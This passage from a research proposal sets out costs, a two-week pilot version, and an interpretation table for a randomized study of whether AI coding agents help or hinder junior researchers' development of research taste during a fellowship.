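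Finally, the plan should cover people who leave. The researchers should report the intention-to-treat result and how much it would change if those who missed the test had done unusually badly or well. Paying people to attend can reduce the number who miss it. Contractor and Reyes offered students $5 for attending one session and $50 for attending both, and 97% came back for the second.

### What it would cost

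The fellowship already pays for stipends, mentors and most of the computing. The extra costs below are estimates for 340 fellows, assuming that experts cost $119 an hour, as in *TasteVal*, and that raters spend six minutes on each proposal, as in *TASTE*.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Staff for four and a half years at $150,000 a year | $675,000 |
| $1,000 per fellow for keeping to the assigned arm | $340,000 |
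| $500 per fellow for each of the two later tests | $340,000 |
| Rating the proposals from all four rounds | $130,000 |
| Writing and rerunning 400 prediction questions | $100,000 |
| Agents for the hands-on arm after week 12, at $200 a month | $100,000 |
| Fixed-agent problems for 120 people, twice | $50,000 |
| Total | About $1.7 million |

That is about $5,100 per fellow. Computing alone could cost $60,000 for a four-month project with the allowance that Baig and colleagues describe. Recruiting the fellows will probably be harder than funding the study.

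### A two-week version

A cheaper study could use the first two weeks of a fellowship, before projects begin. Everyone would run small experiments on one topic, such as choosing training data for small language models. A random half would use agents and the rest would use the restricted chatbot. At the end, everyone would take an unaided test about other experiments on the same topic and then get agents. If 75 people joined from each of two cohorts, the study would take less than a year and might cost about $150,000. Few people would refuse to take part, and keeping the two groups separate would be much easier for two weeks than for twelve.

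Short studies can find effects. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people in which sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes were enough for performance on mathematics and reading to fall once AI help ended. People can also learn narrow tasks quickly. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, participants who never asked for help took well under an hour to nearly double the number of objects they placed correctly per minute.

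But research taste grows more slowly. If a full fellowship produces an effect of 0.4 that builds up steadily, two weeks would produce about 0.07, and detecting that would take more than 3,500 people per arm. The short version therefore has to test knowledge close to the work fellows have just done. It would miss any benefit that carries over to other topics, and it couldn't measure problem choice, since nobody picks a project.

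It would also be a poor test of BlueDot's argument, because two weeks leave little time for extra experiments to accumulate. At the pace of the invented fellowship, a hands-on junior would finish one experiment and an agent-arm junior would finish two or three. Smaller experiments would raise both numbers, but people who are new to agents might spend much of the two weeks learning to use them.

The short study also couldn't show whether a difference lasts. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the gains from AI help persisted when people answered questions alone immediately afterwards. The paper calls this "carry over" instead of learning, because the test came straight after the task and didn't require people to do a new task. A fellowship could repeat its test months later, but by then the two weeks in which the groups differed would be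 a small part of anyone's experience.

The two-week version is most useful as a pilot. It would show how reliable the test is, how many fellows agree to take part and how often hands-on fellows break the rules. The sample size of the full study depends on all three.

### Reading the results

The researchers should count the experiments that fellows in each arm finish and interpret, not just those they start, because agents make starting easy. This count shows whether agents led to the extra practice that BlueDot expects. In Anthropic's survey, social scientists who used coding agents had started more projects and posted more working papers than others, but there was no evidence that they submitted more to journals. Selection could explain that pattern.

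AI assistance could realistically lead juniors to produce more work while learning less. In Bergh and Vassar's trial, students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the programming tasks and students without it scored 69%, but the ChatGPT group remembered less of the code. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in observational data from millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform for mathematics.

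A lower score in the agent arm would mean that its fellows had learned less than the hands-on fellows, but they might still have improved a great deal since week 0. Trattner gives an example in which people score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. The AI group did no better than the group that practised without AI, but it scored 10 points higher than the group that did not practise. Every fellow does research during the 12 weeks, so the study can only compare one kind of practice with another.

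In the table, "equal" means the confidence interval lies within the margin in the published plan, and "higher" and "lower" mean the interval excludes zero. Unless otherwise noted, the scores come from the unaided prediction test at week 12.

| Agent arm compared with the hands-on arm | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| More experiments, higher scores | BlueDot is right over 12 weeks: the extra experiments taught more than the missing debugging would have |
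| More experiments, equal scores | Agents increase output without a large gain or loss in taste, and fellows probably learn less from each experiment |
| More experiments, lower scores | Feng and Liu, and Karamanis, are right over 12 weeks: extra results did not replace what hands-on work teaches |
| No more experiments, lower scores | Delegation did harm, but BlueDot's argument remains untested because fellows got no extra practice |
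| No more experiments, higher scores | Agents helped in some other way, perhaps by leaving more time to think or read |
| Higher scores with an agent, equal scores without one | Fellows became better at working with agents, with no large change in their own judgment |
| Higher prediction scores, but fewer hidden faults found | Agents helped one part of taste and harmed another, so a programme could allow them and teach fault-finding separately |
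| Equal prediction scores, but higher ratings for proposals | Agents may have improved problem choice, provided that raters could not guess the arm |
| Lower scores in the ordinary agent arm, but not in the arm that predicts and reads code | The two rules prevent the harm, though the study can't say which of them does so |
| Higher scores at week 12, equal scores at year 2 | Agents gave a head start that did not last |
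| Higher scores at week 12, lower scores at year 2 | Hands-on training helped fellows learn more from later work, and the week 12 result was misleading |
| A confidence interval that includes zero and extends beyond the margin | No conclusion about who is right, only a limit on how large the effect could be |
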